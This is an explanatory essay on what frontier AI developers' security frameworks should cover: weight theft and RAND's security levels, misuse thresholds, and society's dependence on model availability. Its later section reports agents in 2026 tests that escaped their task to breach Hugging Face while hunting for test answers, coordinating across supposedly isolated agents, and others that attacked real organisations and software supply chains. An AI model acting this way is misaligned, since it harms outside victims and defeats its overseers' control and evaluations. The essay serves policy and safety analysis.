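# Which threats a frontier AI developer's security framework should cover: theft, misuse and society's dependence on AI

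## What does the scope of a developer's security framework decide?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. These companies publish security frameworks that set out which threats they guard against, how strongly, and how anyone can check. A framework's scope is the set of threats, assets and affected people it covers. Most frameworks focus on the model itself, which thieves might steal, users might misuse, or the developer might lose control of. But hospitals, banks and public offices use these models in their work, and an outage or the withdrawal of a model could harm them without any theft, misuse or loss of control. People disagree about whether a developer's framework should cover that harm too.

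### Models, weights and access

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model without its developer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, compares stolen weights to weights that a developer releases on purpose, except that the stolen copy may have no safeguards.

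Most customers of the leading companies use a model without holding a copy of it. Their software sends a request over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back only the answer. This connection is called an API (application programming interface). A developer can instead publish the weights, so that customers can run the model on their own machines. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the choice between an API and open release among the decisions a developer faces as its models grow more capable.

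Access through an API makes misuse easier to police, because the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It also gives many customers a shared point of failure, because their services stop when the developer's servers stop. The developer can also change the model without the customers doing anything.

### Three kinds of document under one name

People use "security framework" for documents with quite different authors and purposes.

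**Information-security standards** are much older than frontier AI. Public bodies write them for any organisation that runs computers. For example, *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out how federal agencies should rate the importance of their systems. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, adapts this tradition to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI.

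**Developers' own safety frameworks** are policies that companies set for their own models. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and specify a response to each, from restricting access to pausing deployment. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as examples.

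**California law** requires some developers to have such a document. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation).

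In practice these overlap. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they bring national and international standards into their frameworks, so one company document can be at once a voluntary policy, a legal filing and a pointer to older standards. The labels are also a poor guide to what a framework covers, so a reader has to look for its list of threats. Amendments to the bill changed the term "safety and security protocols" to "frontier AI frameworks", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) would keep "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, but it acknowledges that others already count malicious use under safety.

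### Threats and security aims

That list comes from a threat model, which states who or what could cause harm, by which route and with what resources. NIST's glossary entry *threat modeling* refers to the "attack and defense sides" of a system, but an accidental power cut at a data centre involves no attacker. *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes one approach that starts from catalogues of attackers' techniques and another that starts from the activities a risk manager must carry out. A developer who works only from a catalogue of attacks will leave out failures that nobody intended.

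Information security has three classic aims, and NIST defines each by its loss:

- Confidentiality fails when someone gains unauthorised access to information. For a model, the obvious case is an outsider copying the weights.
- Integrity fails when someone changes or destroys information without authority, for instance by altering the weights.
- Availability fails when people cannot reach the information or the system. One older definition in NIST's glossary entry *availability* adds that service must come "within an acceptable period of time".

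Availability has thus been a standard part of security for decades, so a framework could cover outages without stretching the term. It is harder to decide whose losses count. Under FIPS 199, an agency rates each security aim low, moderate or high by the harm that a failure would do to its own operations, its assets or individuals. Loss of life and inability to perform a primary function both rate as high. A developer that used this method and looked mainly at its own operations might rate a day's outage as moderate because it would lose some revenue and anger some customers, while a hospital that ran on the model could rate the same outage as high. The developer could count the hospital's patients as "individuals", but only if it knew that they depended on its model.

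### Use, reliance and dependence

Some of a developer's customers are part of critical infrastructure. US law, as published on govinfo, defines this as systems and assets "so vital" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Standard examples are power, water, health care and payments. But a power company that uses a model to draft newsletters does not make the grid depend on that model, so it helps to distinguish three conditions.

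An organisation *uses* a model when the model does some of the organisation's work. It *relies* on the model when staff or software routinely act on its output without redoing the work. A service *depends* on the model when it cannot keep working acceptably if it loses the model for longer than it can tolerate.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes how UK financial rules require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the longest or largest disruption they will accept, and to show that they can stay within it. One can test for dependence by comparing that tolerance with how quickly an acceptable substitute can start and how long it can last. Suppose a service can tolerate four hours without its model, and trained staff can switch to paper in one hour. The service then relies on the model but does not depend on it, as long as the paper system holds.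 If the staff who know the paper system leave, the service becomes dependent on the model even though the software hasn't changed.

The European Union's *CER directive* (2022), on the resilience of critical entities, has governments consider similar factors when judging how serious a disruption would be: how many users rely on the service, how far other sectors depend on it, and how severe and long the effects could be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the availability of alternatives, and cautions that even a widespread infrastructure failure would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. Dependence can still be serious when the potential harm is far smaller than that.

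### The narrow and the broad conception

On the narrow conception, security means protecting the model from theft and protecting the public from the model's dangerous use or behaviour. Work within this conception varies in scope. The research institute RAND concentrated on theft of the weights, while *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers most of the overlap between cybersecurity and AI. The UK government's nine processes of 2023 are also narrow in this sense. They include security controls for weights, testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring for misuse, but none is about keeping a customer's service running.

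The broad conception covers all of this and also the continued safe operation of the services and institutions that rely on the model. Shelby draws a distinction that fits this difference fairly well. Rules for trustworthy AI concern whether a system is "fit to be relied upon", while rules for operational resilience concern whether the service survives when the system can't be relied upon. A service can depend entirely on an accurate, fair and well-documented model and still have no rehearsed fallback.

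The resilience rules Shelby describes apply mainly to the bank that buys the model, with a separate regime for suppliers whose failure would threaten the whole sector. These rules show that regulating continuity is practical, but they don't settle whether it belongs in a frontier developer's own framework.

### What a threat gains by being in scope

A framework's scope most directly affects which threats a developer protects against, and so where it spends money. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that assigns a security level for the model weights to each dangerous capability. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons gets level 2, the ability to accelerate AI research gets level 3, and the ability to automate it gets level 4. The levels are based on weighing the harm a leak could do against how much the security could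 hinder innovation. Threats the framework doesn't list are never weighed this way. Developers still spend money on keeping their servers running because customers pay for it, but the market then determines how much is enough.

A developer can put a threat in scope without paying for defences against it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies kept earlier voluntary promises, which found that they did worst on securing model weights, even though everyone agrees that theft of weights is in scope.

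Scope also determines what developers test for. SB 53 requires large developers to assess whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", which the definition in AGORA limits with two conditions. First, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Second, the harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An outage that killed 60 patients would meet the first condition but not the second, so it would fall outside the definition.

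A framework's scope also limits what outside auditors can check. According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030 of whether developers complied with "their own safety protocols". Those auditors could have faulted a developer for breaking its protocol but not for leaving a threat out of it. The enacted law does not require such audits. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and it forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, but both duties extend only to what the framework covers.

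SB 53 also gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people face imminent death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents with a closed list. If the list omits a type of failure, officials may never build up the record they would need to judge whether the omission matters.

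### An invented example: one hospital network, six events

In this invented case, a network of eight hospitals uses one frontier model, through an API, to run emergency triage (deciding which patients staff see first) and to schedule beds and operations. The table shows how each conception treats six events, and whether the developer would have to report each one to California.

| Event | Narrow conception | Broad conception | Incident report under SB 53 |
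|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders copy the weights | Covered | Covered | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Intruders alter the weights | Covered, as tampering with the model | Covered, along with the hospitals' ability to notice bad triage and fall back | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| A user obtains dangerous help, say with a pathogen | Covered | Covered | Only if harm on the catastrophic scale follows |
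| The model acts beyond its authority, say by cancelling operations | Covered | Covered, along with restoring the schedule | If loss of control causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| The service is down for a day | Not covered | Covered | No |
| The developer withdraws the model | Not covered | Covered | No |

If intruders copy a model's weights, hospitals that use the model for triage keep running as usual, and the danger is to the wider public later. An outage harms the patients waiting at those hospitals but doesn't make the wider public less safe.

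Both conceptions cover an intruder altering a model's weights. If the developer instead shipped an ordinary update that happened to make the model worse at spotting sepsis, patients would suffer the same harm, but the narrow conception would not cover it because the change was authorised. Shelby calls this kind of failure silent degradation, in which the system keeps answering on time and in the right format while the answers get worse. A monitor that checks only for outages would not detect it.

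Attackers can also do damage without touching the model. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals and supplier notices. Someone corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine. The equivalent in the hospitals would be a doctored triage protocol. A framework built around the model could easily miss this, because the weights are intact and nobody has asked the model for anything dangerous, even though it is an attack in the traditional sense.

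Withdrawal of a model is the most unusual row in the table because a narrow framework can cause it. If testing shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, the framework may require the developer to pause deployment. The framework would then have worked as the developer intended, but hospitals that rely on the model for triage would have lost their triage system.

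How much they lose depends on their fallbacks. Suppose triage can stop for one hour, and nurses can switch to paper within 20 minutes but can only keep that up for two days. Scheduling can stop for two days, but nobody remembers how to do it manually. Testing a replacement model for either service takes three weeks. A one-day outage then stays within both limits. If the developer withdraws the model without warning, both services fail after two days and stay down for another 19. With three weeks' notice, neither fails, provided the replacement passes its tests.

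## Why did the first frameworks centre on stolen model weights?

The safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2023 promised stronger security for riskier models, but RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that frameworks of this kind did not yet contain concrete security plans. To help developers write such plans, RAND offered a scale that measures how well a company protects a model's weights from theft. Its terms now appear in company frameworks and draft standards.

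### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 by the count in the report's conclusion), 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The others were government security staff, security specialists from industry, experts on insider threats, and independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier companies. None of these groups represented the hospitals, banks and other customers that use the models.

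RAND built the scale in four steps:

1. It sorted attackers into five classes by their skills, numbers, time, money and existing access.
2. It listed 38 attack vectors, which are routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. They range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere.
3. Experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, usually against an average technology company with only basic security.
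4. RAND placed each defence in the lowest level that needs it. If only state agencies can carry out an attack, the defence against it first appears at level 4.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of their operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Commercial security products, access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
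| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
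| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A network cut off from the outside world, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The levels also differ in what the developer must assume about the attacker. At SL2, the developer ignores insiders. At SL3, it assumes the attacker may be an employee or may know of software flaws nobody else has found. At SL4, it stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points.

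RAND defines the highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts agreed on the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND describes the levels as benchmarks, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company's claim to be "at SL3" is therefore rough unless the company also says which measures it has taken and who checked them.

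### Two reasons for choosing weights

Weights are one part of an AI system, which also includes the model's design, its training data and the computers it runs on. RAND gave two reasons for concentrating on the weights.

One reason is that weights hold most of the value of training. To build a comparable model, a rival needs data, chips, good engineering and a lot of money. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights can skip the training, but still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that training fills with numbers, but might be able to infer it from the weights. Once the thief has the model running, nobody can filter the thief's requests or close the thief's account.

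The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than ideas or data. Many engineers have to know a model's architecture, and any of them could reveal it from memory. Training data often comes from public websites, so the developer never had sole control of it. But a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file either, so a developer can have its staff use the model through software that doesn't give them access to the file.

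Only the first reason is about danger. The second is about where effort is effective, and it would hold even if another threat did more harm.

### What the 2024 study left out

RAND limited its study to the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. Mimicry includes training a second model to imitate the first one's answers. RAND did not study integrity, availability, misuse through legitimate APIs or plans for limiting harm after a theft, though it said these also "play important roles". Its list of attack vectors therefore leaves out, for example, poisoned training data, which can corrupt a model without anyone stealing it.

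A developer could reach SL5 and still run a service that fails every week. When the study mentions availability, it is mostly as an obstacle to isolating the weights, and SL5 gives security strong priority over availability.

This is a reasonable limit for one study, and RAND stated it openly. The study's conclusion also called for work on all three security aims for the other parts of an AI system. The limit is a problem only if a developer or regulator treats the levels as a complete measure of AI security.

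### Does theft come first because nobody can undo it?

Another argument for putting theft first is that nobody can reverse it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about weights that developers publish on purpose, and it also applies to stolen weights once the thief passes them on. An outage, by contrast, ends when the servers come back. On this view, a company with limited money should first prevent the harm it can't repair.

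I think the argument wrongly equates reversing an event with reversing its harm. If a patient dies because a hospital's triage system was down for a day, restoring the service doesn't reverse the death. Conversely, a thief might copy the weights and never do anything dangerous with them, in which case the theft would be permanent but wouldn't harm the public.

The thief's advantage may also fade. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best openly released ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a comparable model within about a year of the theft. A year's lead could still matter a great deal to a hostile state or a terrorist group. Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to the abilities that matter for weapons, and developers may choose never to openly release models with those abilities.

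Part of the case for protecting weights before ideas must be that weights are easier to guard. Irreversibility also can't explain this order, because a rival can't unlearn a stolen training method. If permanence were the deciding factor, developers would protect their research secrets first.

The argument does support spending early to prevent theft. A hospital can limit the damage from an outage by switching to paper or to another supplier. A developer can do much less once its model weights have been stolen, so most of its defence has to be in place beforehand. But this doesn't justify leaving outages out of a framework, because a developer can cover both threats and still spend far more on theft.

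### From security level 5 to a draft standard

Some SL5 defences take years to build, so a developer that expects to need them has to start early. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned RAND's top level into draft requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from frontier AI companies. The group wants these companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft concentrates on measures with long lead times and builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that many high-security organisations already use. It covers five areas:

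- **Network:** The company keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only approved code. Each enclave stays inside one facility, and a physical limit caps how fast data can leave it.
- **Buildings:** Staff work in shielded rooms modelled on US government rooms for classified intelligence. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.
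- **Chips:** The AI chips decrypt the weights only inside the chip, and they protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them.
- **People:** The company vets and monitors staff more closely the more access they have, and two people must approve critical operations on the models.
- **Supplies:** The company checks hardware for tampering, and it holds data from outside in a separate area until it has screened it.

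The limit on data leaving the enclave backs up the other layers by slowing an intruder who has beaten all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte per second. Copying the weights would take about 23 days. The model's written answers can still get out because they are far smaller.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that commercial AI chips don't yet have all the protections the draft calls for, and that nobody has a reliable way to detect malicious data from a skilled attacker. They also acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help.

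The draft's aims are confidentiality, integrity and availability, but most of its main measures protect confidentiality. Approved code, hardware checks and data screening also protect integrity. Guards and vetting help availability by making sabotage harder, but none of the main measures is a backup or a recovery plan. What a company has to build also depends on which threats it considers. If it worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys, it can apply a different part of the building standard than if it also worries about sabotage.

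The draft's main use case, a company close to automating its own AI research, partly explains this. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get a growing share of its models' value from using them internally rather than selling access. The isolated network is for developing, training and using models inside the company. A hospital that reaches a model over the internet could not connect to it, so the availability promised in the draft is availability to the developer.

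### From weights to research ideas

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, which the 2024 study had set aside as harder to protect. These are techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

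Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. A file of weights can stay on a few servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads at the same time. Some of the most important insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The experts worried most about staff who talk too freely at conferences, employees who leave, and spies who recruit insiders.

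The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The five insight security levels apply this increasingly strictly. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. At level 3, the company sets up formal compartments with lists of who may enter each. Level 4 separates the compartments with encryption. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

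Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model straight away. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can use it in every model they train afterwards. Which theft is worse depends on the thief. A small criminal group would gain more from the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the insight.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restrict their study to loss of confidentiality and discuss integrity and availability only where they affect it. Between 2024 and 2026, this line of research moved from an asset that is fairly easy to guard to one that is much harder to guard. It still dealt with the same harm, in which an outsider obtains something the developer wanted to keep to itself.

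### How well developers protect weights now

There is little public evidence on this, and the available assessments differ in tone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varies between developers and may be insufficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of the measures in the lower levels.

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, gives the harshest assessment. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the leading companies' public commitments show no plan to secure their systems robustly. Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2) for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. According to Nevo, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism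 significantly more likely.

Nevo judged the second versions of both companies' frameworks, and a company may do more than it promises in public. The essay also argues for a large government programme, and stressing the shortfall strengthens that case. Still, the commitments are a reasonable place to start, because outsiders can't easily check what a company does beyond them.

There is little public evidence of model weights being stolen. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It cited news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. Both findings can be true because someone with permission to hold a copy can leak it without breaking in.

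A serious breach in July 2026 does not appear to change this. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but the article does not mention any stolen weights.

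The breach raises a problem for RAND's scale, which sorts attackers by their number of skilled people, time and budget. According to ITPro, the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw, then combined several weaknesses to reach Hugging Face's servers. If software can do this work for attackers, a small group might do what RAND expected only of a larger one. The levels would still describe useful defences, but the budgets in the table would be poor predictors of who can beat them.

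The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that current defences work. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole weights to study or use in secret would have no reason to announce it, and the developer might not notice for years. This doesn't show that any such theft has happened.

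### Is the highest level worth its cost?

The main objection to SL5 is that it would cost too much and slow research down. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Under the draft standard, staff could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on physical storage devices. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Nevo acknowledges that a company that adopted SL5 alone could also fall behind its competitors.

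Nevo replies that the United States should develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. Nevo calls this "optionality" and argues that it does not in itself slow AI progress. Thiergart and colleagues take the same approach with their six-month target for switching SL5 on.

I think this answers the concern about speed well, but the concern about cost less well. Researchers can carry on as usual until someone activates the higher level. But the buildings, chips and vetted staff must be in place before the option is of any use, so much of the money is spent whether or not anyone uses it. Nevo would limit the risk by starting with a feasibility study and small prototype sites.

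The option also depends on someone noticing the need in time. If a company discovers after training that a model is dangerous and then needs six months to activate SL5, the weights have weaker protection for those six months. Nevo suggests that the prototype sites could also house such models in an emergency.

Nevo argues that market incentives will lead developers to buy too little security, because a developer bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. Nevo is writing about attacks, but the argument applies just as well to outages, where most of the harm may fall on customers and the people they serve.

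## How did misuse and the model's own actions become security threats?

Stolen weights are dangerous mainly because of what a thief could do with the model. A paying customer might do some of the same things through an API, so a developer that worries about theft also has to worry about misuse by its own users. The threat from models' own actions became hard to ignore in 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to.

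Developers' safety frameworks cover misuse as well as theft. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains how companies choose which dangers to include. The Forum is an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members' frameworks use capability thresholds to set how well the company must protect a model based on what the model can do.

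### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a rule that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer must add safeguards before releasing the model or training it further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such rules let companies prepare for dangers that don't exist yet without paying for every safeguard too early.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, is a good example. The process has four steps:

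1. **Name the danger.** The company works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, such as a biological attack. It then defines the smallest set of abilities the model would need. This is a "critical capability level".
2. **Test for it.** Before a new frontier model's first release, staff test it on the scenarios from step 1. They aim to give it suitable tools and computing power, because attackers may do the same. An "alert threshold" set a little below the critical level warns that a model may soon reach it.
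3. **Put safeguards on use.** These can include training the model to refuse, monitoring requests, verifying users and closing accounts. The company tests whether people can get around them. It then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body decides whether to allow release.
4. **Secure the weights.** Each critical level comes with a recommended security level, based on RAND's scale.

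Step 3 depends on step 4, because someone who steals or alters the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Google DeepMind therefore designs its weight security to prevent both theft and unauthorised changes. In information security terms, this covers confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. A model that could help someone carry out a smaller chemical or biological attack now needs safeguards, but not a safety case.

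The four-step rule allows exceptions. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what similar models have, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that when companies compare themselves in this way, the result can be "risk creep", in which each model adds only a little risk to what is already available but the increases add up. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

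### Why some dangers call for more security than others

Version 3.1 raised the recommended level for all three misuse dangers to "2+". Only AI research has a higher recommended level. Level 2+ builds on RAND's level 2 with measures such as background checks and a response team on call around the clock, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The increase partly answers Nevo's complaint that the earlier level was too weak.

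| Dangerous ability | Recommended level | Reason to protect the weights | Reason not to go higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these attacks are hard to defend against, so a leak could do great damage | The people who would gain most have modest resources and are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Helping with major cyberattacks | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm, and more security would slow innovation |
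| Manipulating people in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Misuse could cause harm on a large scale | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially accelerating AI research | 3 | A thief could move faster towards more powerful models, leaving society less able to adapt | The speed-up would come from models combined with a company's workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
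| Fully automating AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computers could soon have far more powerful models | None: the danger justifies a substantial cost to innovation, but the whole field must adopt the level |

A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to someone who could never have broken in, or publish them for anyone to download. The reasoning about weapons doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that whoever steals the model will also use it.

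The reasoning about cyberattacks and manipulation is more relevant to society's dependence on AI. Google DeepMind recommends less security for models capable of either than it otherwise might, because it expects society to cope with a leak. For cyberattacks, that means banks, hospitals and power companies would have to improve their defences quickly enough. The recommendation already depends partly on the strength of outside institutions, but the framework includes no test of that strength.

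### How companies choose the dangers

The companies use threat modelling to choose which dangers to list. The Frontier Model Forum describes two starting points. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it. Or they can begin with what models can do and ask how those abilities might cause harm, either through misuse or by accident. Analysts then use expert surveys, workshops, exercises and historical comparisons to turn a broad worry into a detailed scenario that a company can test.

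According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

- **Added risk:** The model makes the harm more likely or worse than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
- **Severity and scale:** The harm could affect many people or cost tens of billions of dollars. That is well above the damage threshold in California's SB 53.
- **Credibility:** There is a believable path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
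- **Speed or permanence:** The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to reverse once it starts.

Companies can handle non-catastrophic risks through their ordinary policies. The argument for treating catastrophic risks separately is that a company can't learn from its first mistake if that mistake is a catastrophe.

By mid-2025 the Forum's members were moving towards agreement on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways. Every member's framework included at least two of them. The Forum included cyberattacks because they could hit several critical systems at once and disrupt essential services. So the loss of essential services already counts as a harm in these frameworks, but only if someone uses a model to attack those services.

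This emphasis on attackers is unusual. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk management in aviation concentrates more on preventing unintended failures than on misuse. It also says that companies can add new dangers to their lists as understanding improves, and suggests using the four features to decide which to add. But few companies have committed to looking for dangers they haven't already listed. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks, most got close to zero on this point. The scores are based on published commitments and don't measure what companies do in practice.

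### When the model is the source of the attack

Misuse and theft both involve a person who wants to do harm. A model can also cause harm by pursuing a goal in a way that its operator never intended. This risk is greater for AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run programs, visit websites and take other actions with little supervision.

Google DeepMind also has a threshold for a model's own actions. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. For misuse, the company requires safeguards on use only when outsiders get access. For a model's own actions, it also requires them for risky uses inside the company, because an agent could do harm before any customer has seen it.

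Developers had made little progress on measures against loss of control by 2025. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored their frameworks that year, it found that companies typically described open research questions instead of such measures. Events the following summer showed why the measures were needed.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began as an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company found out that its own agents had probably been responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

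METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. ITPro had reported that they were looking for its answers.

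The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. In August 2026 it disclosed an incident in its own testing, which it revisited in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had given agents internet access during a hacking test so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people and organisations. A later AISI investigation looked at why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust.

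Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* mentions a series of other cases in which frontier models hacked organisations, including governments, during testing. Newer models may not behave better. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

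In both cases above, the agents were taking a hacking test, so attacking computers was part of their task. The cases show that agents can go far beyond the targets they are given, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an agent that books hospital appointments would attack anyone. The UK case also happened at a government laboratory, and a developer's own framework may do little to control how someone else tests its model.

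### A new kind of incident

Established definitions of a security incident fit these events poorly because they focus on the system that is damaged. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), proposed the term "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It means an incident in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The term describes an incident by its source, an AI system, rather than by the computer system targeted, as "cybersecurity incident" does.

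The same event can be a control incident for one company and a cybersecurity incident for another, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of an agent that moves physical equipment or makes payments without permission.

The word "uninstructed" excludes some similar events. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the agencies would not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident, because an adversary gave the instruction. The victim might suffer the same harm in both cases, so a developer has to guard against hostile instructions and against an agent that goes too far without them.

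### What changed after the incidents

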